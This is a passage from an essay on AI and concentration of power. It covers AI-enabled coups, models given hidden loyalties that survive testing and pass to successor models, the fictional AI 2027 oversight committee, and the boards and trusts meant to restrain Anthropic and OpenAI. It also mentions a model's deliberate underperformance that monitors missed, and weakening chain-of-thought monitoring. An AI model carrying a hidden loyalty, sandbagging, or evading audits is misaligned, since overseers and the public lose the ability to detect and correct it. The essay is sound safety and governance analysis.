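Even if competition survives, it may leave very few people in charge. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that there might be one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest models. About ten models would then decide almost everything. Five companies would be better than one, because any of them could object to what another was doing. But their chief executives could also agree on something the public would reject.

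A slowdown would make competition more effective. Axios reports that the July plan for a verified slowdown lists concentrated power among the problems that a longer timeline would ease. In the example above, limiting the leader to twice the ordinary pace would reduce its lead over Rival B from 12 months of progress to six.

### AI-enabled coups

People who seize power by force usually need soldiers and officials to help them, or at least not to resist. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this need and let a small group, or even one person, stage a coup in an established democracy.

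A leader could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader. Today, a president who wanted to cancel an election would have to find officers willing to enforce the order, and some would refuse. Military robots trained to obey the president would carry it out. The head of an AI company could similarly use loyal AI systems to replace researchers who might refuse to work on a dangerous project.

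Someone with access to an AI model's training could also give it a hidden loyalty, teaching it to serve them while behaving normally in tests. If the model then helped to build its successor, it could give the successor the same loyalty. After a few generations, that person would no longer need to interfere with the training. Investigators might then find no trace of human tampering in the newest model's records, and the army might already be using that model. *AI 2027* includes a version of this that might be legal. If a company's rules require its models to obey the chief executive, the chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal.

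A third route is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few company leaders or officials could use them to design weapons, break into computers, persuade the public and plan strategy, while their opponents had nothing comparable. The danger grows as the lead over opponents' systems widens. A company can also keep its best model secret by using it only internally.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies write and enforce rules against using AI for coups, audit their models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that companies could train automated researchers to refuse to help anyone secretly change the goals of future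 models.

Using several suppliers is probably the most reliable of these safeguards, because it still helps if one supplier's audit misses something. Audits alone are less convincing, because a loyalty that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances could be even harder to find than the deliberate underperformance that OpenAI's monitors missed in GPT-6 Astra. Sharing the strongest systems is also risky, since anyone with access could misuse them or let them be stolen. Giving a legislature or a court supervised access would be less risky than giving each party its own copy.

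Nobody has staged a coup like this, and the most alarming versions would require systems far more capable than today's. But companies need to start looking for hidden loyalties before such systems exist, because a model could inherit one from a much weaker predecessor.

### The oversight committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes how a small group might come to control automated researchers. In October 2027, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo in which researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, warn that its newest model may be working against the company. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. In the more hopeful of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, a result that two changed votes would have reversed.

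The committee later has between ten and twenty members, half of them technology executives and half government officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the document that sets out the models' goals. Each member, with their staff and AI assistants, can also read the logs of everyone else's conversations with the models, so nobody can secretly ask a superhuman adviser how to outmanoeuvre the others.

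These rules protect committee members from each other better than they protect the public from the committee. Before the 2028 election, the committee decides how much help the candidates may get from its AI. It gives both major parties equal access, partly out of principle and partly because a member might otherwise go public. When voters ask the vice president who controls the AI, he gives no details. His opponent wants Congress to control it, but the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow.

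Eventually the committee must either give up control of the AI or use that control to end democratic government. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider both outcomes plausible. If members disagree, those who favour democracy could alert Congress while the AI systems are not all working for one side. But members who fear prosecution, or who simply want power, could get rid of their opponents with the help of an AI that is very good at strategy.

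The scenario assumes that AI becomes superhuman at research in 2027, that one American company leads the rest, and that the government merges the other companies into the leader. It also assumes that alignment succeeds once OpenBrain returns to models that reason in plain English. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their technical assumptions optimistic and don't recommend this course. Kokotajlo described it to Rodriguez as a "terrifying path".

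The assumption that researchers can read a model's reasoning looks weaker now than it did in 2025, since OpenAI's chief scientist says the company can rely on its models' chains of thought less and less. This matters for human power grabs as well as for AI that disobeys, because one reason nobody in the story plants a hidden loyalty is that the researchers could read about it in the model's reasoning.

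### Whether boards and trusts can stop the research

Real AI companies already have bodies that are supposed to restrain their leaders. At Anthropic, this body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public in November, describes the trustees as financially disinterested and independent. They can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

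According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of the company's seven directors, though one of those seats requires additional approval. The general vote elects the other three, and the founders' share of that vote is enough to decide them by itself. Existing trustees choose new ones and can serve any number of one-year terms. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company, but their shares carry no vote on general matters, so they can't vote out directors who slow the research.

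Under Delaware law, a company's board directs its business, so four of Anthropic's directors could order a pause in internal research and replace a chief executive who refused. The trustees cannot stop a training run themselves and have to work through those directors. The trustees also advise the company, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* mentions a right to advance notice of certain important board decisions.

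The trust's majority may also be less secure than it looks. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the founders need the employees' consent, which is a check on them but could become easier to obtain as agents replace staff. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Anthropic says the trust gained its majority when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan knows a heavily regulated industry, but will probably need independent experts to judge whether a research agent is dangerous.

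A long pause would also be expensive. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30. The company raised about $117 billion from share sales, so it could afford a short pause. But directors who ordered a long one would be abandoning the plan that investors had just funded.

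OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 gave a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, but that wording doesn't clearly cover a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's board can stop research more directly, by reversing the chief executive's decision to continue. But at the time of the reorganisation, every director of the company also sat on the foundation's board, so the foundation was largely supervising itself.

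Both companies are public benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. This gives their directors a legal defence if they put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't oblige them to pause. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

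Structures like these have a short and discouraging history. Only three companies have given guardians of their mission power over investors, according to a Fortune (2026) report on a Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. One ended in "spectacular failure" and another has "already melted down once". Three cases are too few to show that the idea can't work, but OpenAI's crisis in 2023 showed that a board can have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to use it.

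If AI agents did most of the research, employees could no longer undo a board's decision by threatening to leave. This would help a board remove a reckless chief executive, but only if the agents obeyed the board. Before any dispute begins, a board should therefore decide who may give orders to research agents and make sure it can revoke that person's access.

### Who should have the final authority

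Executives know the research best and can act fastest. But they often have the most to gain from continuing it, and if their AI agents were obedient, they would not need anyone else's agreement. A board or nonprofit can put the company's mission ahead of profit and replace the executives. It usually fails because it learns about the research from the people it is supposed to supervise, and increasingly from reports their agents write.

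Another possibility is to require several parties to agree, such as the executives, the trustees, an outside auditor and a regulator, so that one honest party can block an abuse. This fails if the parties collude, as they might if all of them stood to gain. They can also deadlock, and the outcome then depends on the default. One reckless party can keep the research going if a pause needs everyone's consent, while a rule that continuing needs everyone's consent lets one party stop it, perhaps for selfish reasons. In *AI 2027*, a pause needed a majority of the committee. Had the company needed unanimous consent to keep using the suspect model, a single worried member could have ended its use.

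Unlike a company's board, a government can answer to voters and courts, and its decisions can bind every company in the country. But a government also commands the police and the army. If the same few officials also controlled the automated researchers, they would have the means to carry out the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe. The secrecy around the US government's powers over new models in 2026 makes this worry harder to dismiss.

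Only an international body could assure rival countries that none of them will use automated research to overpower the others. Kokotajlo and colleagues distinguish a joint research project (a "CERN for AI") from a regulator (an "IAEA for AI", after the agency that inspects nuclear sites). A joint project would own the strongest AI, and if its leaders abused that AI, there might be nobody outside the project strong enough to resist. A regulator would be less dangerous, but it would depend on governments letting its inspectors in. North Korea expelled the nuclear agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

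Joint consent is the best of these options for deciding whom automated researchers obey. Changes to whom they obey are rarely urgent, and may be impossible to undo once a model has passed them on to its successors. But waiting for everyone to agree could take too long when a dangerous experiment needs to be stopped, so each party should be able to order a short pause alone, with the others deciding soon afterwards whether to extend it. Some pauses would turn out to be unnecessary, but losing a few days is much less harmful than a hidden loyalty in every later model.

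These powers have to be built into the computers as well as the contracts. If the executives alone control the data centre, they can ignore a trustee's veto. The training system could reject any change to a model's goals unless every party had approved it with its own digital key. Outsiders also need to know that the arrangement exists and what it controls. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if a company had fully automated its AI research, it would be "unacceptable" for the public to find out six months later. In the worked example, the leader would have made two years of progress by then.
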